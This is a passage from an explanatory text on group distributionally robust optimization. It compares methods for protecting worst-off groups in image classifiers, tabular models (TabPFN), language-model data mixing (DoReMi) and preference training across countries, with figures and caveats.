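Counterfactual knowledge distillation performed best on average, with a worst-group accuracy of 63 percent. An image generator alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the picture now shows something else. If only the watermark changed, the altered picture keeps its old label and joins the training data as a new example of the rare group.

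This comparison favors the winning method. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model that the researchers had trained on balanced data, and the other methods never received that data. DFR had to reuse pictures that the network had already fitted, and group DRO started from a finished, biased network instead of training one from scratch. The winning method also appears to come from one of the study's two authors. The results are better evidence of how little the standard methods achieve with eight examples than of which alternative to use.

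### Adjusting a pretrained model for tables

Developers increasingly start from a large pretrained model, and changing a small part of it may be enough to protect the worst-served group. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues applied group DRO to TabPFN, which predicts the label of one table row from other rows whose labels are known. TabPFN gives each labeled row a share of its attention, and the probability of a label is the total share of the rows with that label.

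Kim and colleagues simulated data with two common and two rare groups. For a typical row from a rare group, only 23 percent of the model's attention went to known rows from the same group. The rest went to other groups, where the same inputs could mean something different. They then trained only a small network that controls these shares, with 8,320 parameters, or 0.016 percent of the model. After this training, 56 percent of the attention went to known rows from the same group.

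The method needs no group labels. It sorts the training rows by label, divides each set into clusters of similar rows, and treats every cluster as a group. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy for real groups, each a combination of a label and a recorded attribute. Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9 to 72.6 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 48.0 percent, while training the whole model with group DRO raised it to 69.0 percent, so most of the gain came from the objective rather than the choice of parameters.

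Average accuracy, with each group weighted equally, also rose from 73.8 to 79.3 percent, but this doesn't show how accuracy changed under the original mix of groups. The clusters can also be a poor substitute for real groups. When Kim and colleagues predicted incomes in Massachusetts, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0 to 70.9 percent.

### Topics and text sources as groups

Group DRO should depend less on strong regularization in language models than in image classifiers. Many different words can plausibly follow a sentence, so a language model can't bring its loss on varied text close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between groups therefore arise naturally in generative models, even without strong regularization.

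But some text is harder to predict, however good the model is. Fiction is less predictable than code, for example, so plain group DRO would keep giving weight to fiction, as it does to a group with noisy labels. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* by comparing the model's loss on each topic with that of a much simpler model. Their groups were topics that a program found in the text. They trained on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news and tested only on reviews, where perplexity was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

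*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar comparison to set the proportions of sources in pretraining. The groups are sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. Developers first train a small reference model on the original mix. They then train a second small model with group DRO, using the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's:

$$\text{excess loss}_g = L_g(\text{second model}) - L_g(\text{reference model})$$

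Suppose the second model's loss is 3.2 on fiction and 1.2 on code, and the reference model's is 3.2 and 0.9. The excess loss is 0 for fiction and 0.3 for code, so code gets more weight, whereas plain group DRO would give more weight to fiction. The average weights during this training become the proportions of each kind of text in the training data for a much larger model. Xie and colleagues used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the mix for a model with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the original mix, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

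Here, a method designed to protect the worst group raised the average too. But the comparison with a reference model could hide the gaps that matter to small groups of users. If the original mix contains very little text in a dialect, the reference model will predict that dialect badly. The second model's excess loss will then be small even if more text in the dialect would have helped a lot. Dialects are also spread across many sources, so a better mix of sources doesn't necessarily contain more of any dialect.

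### People with different preferences as groups

In preference training, a group can be a set of people, such as those from one country. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives each group a weight in direct preference optimization and raises the weight of groups whose preferences the model predicts poorly. In tests on survey answers from different countries, the method improved results for the worst-off group and made losses more equal across groups. The tests measured how well the model predicted each group's choices, not how useful its answers were in conversation. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method in which a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt.

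Weighting groups differently in training can't resolve a real disagreement between them if the model has no information about who is asking. Suppose that 80 percent of one group prefers a short answer to a question and 80 percent of another prefers a long one. Minimizing the worst group's loss would make the model equally likely to give either, so each group would get its majority's preferred answer only half the time. To do better, the model needs more information, such as the user's stated preference.
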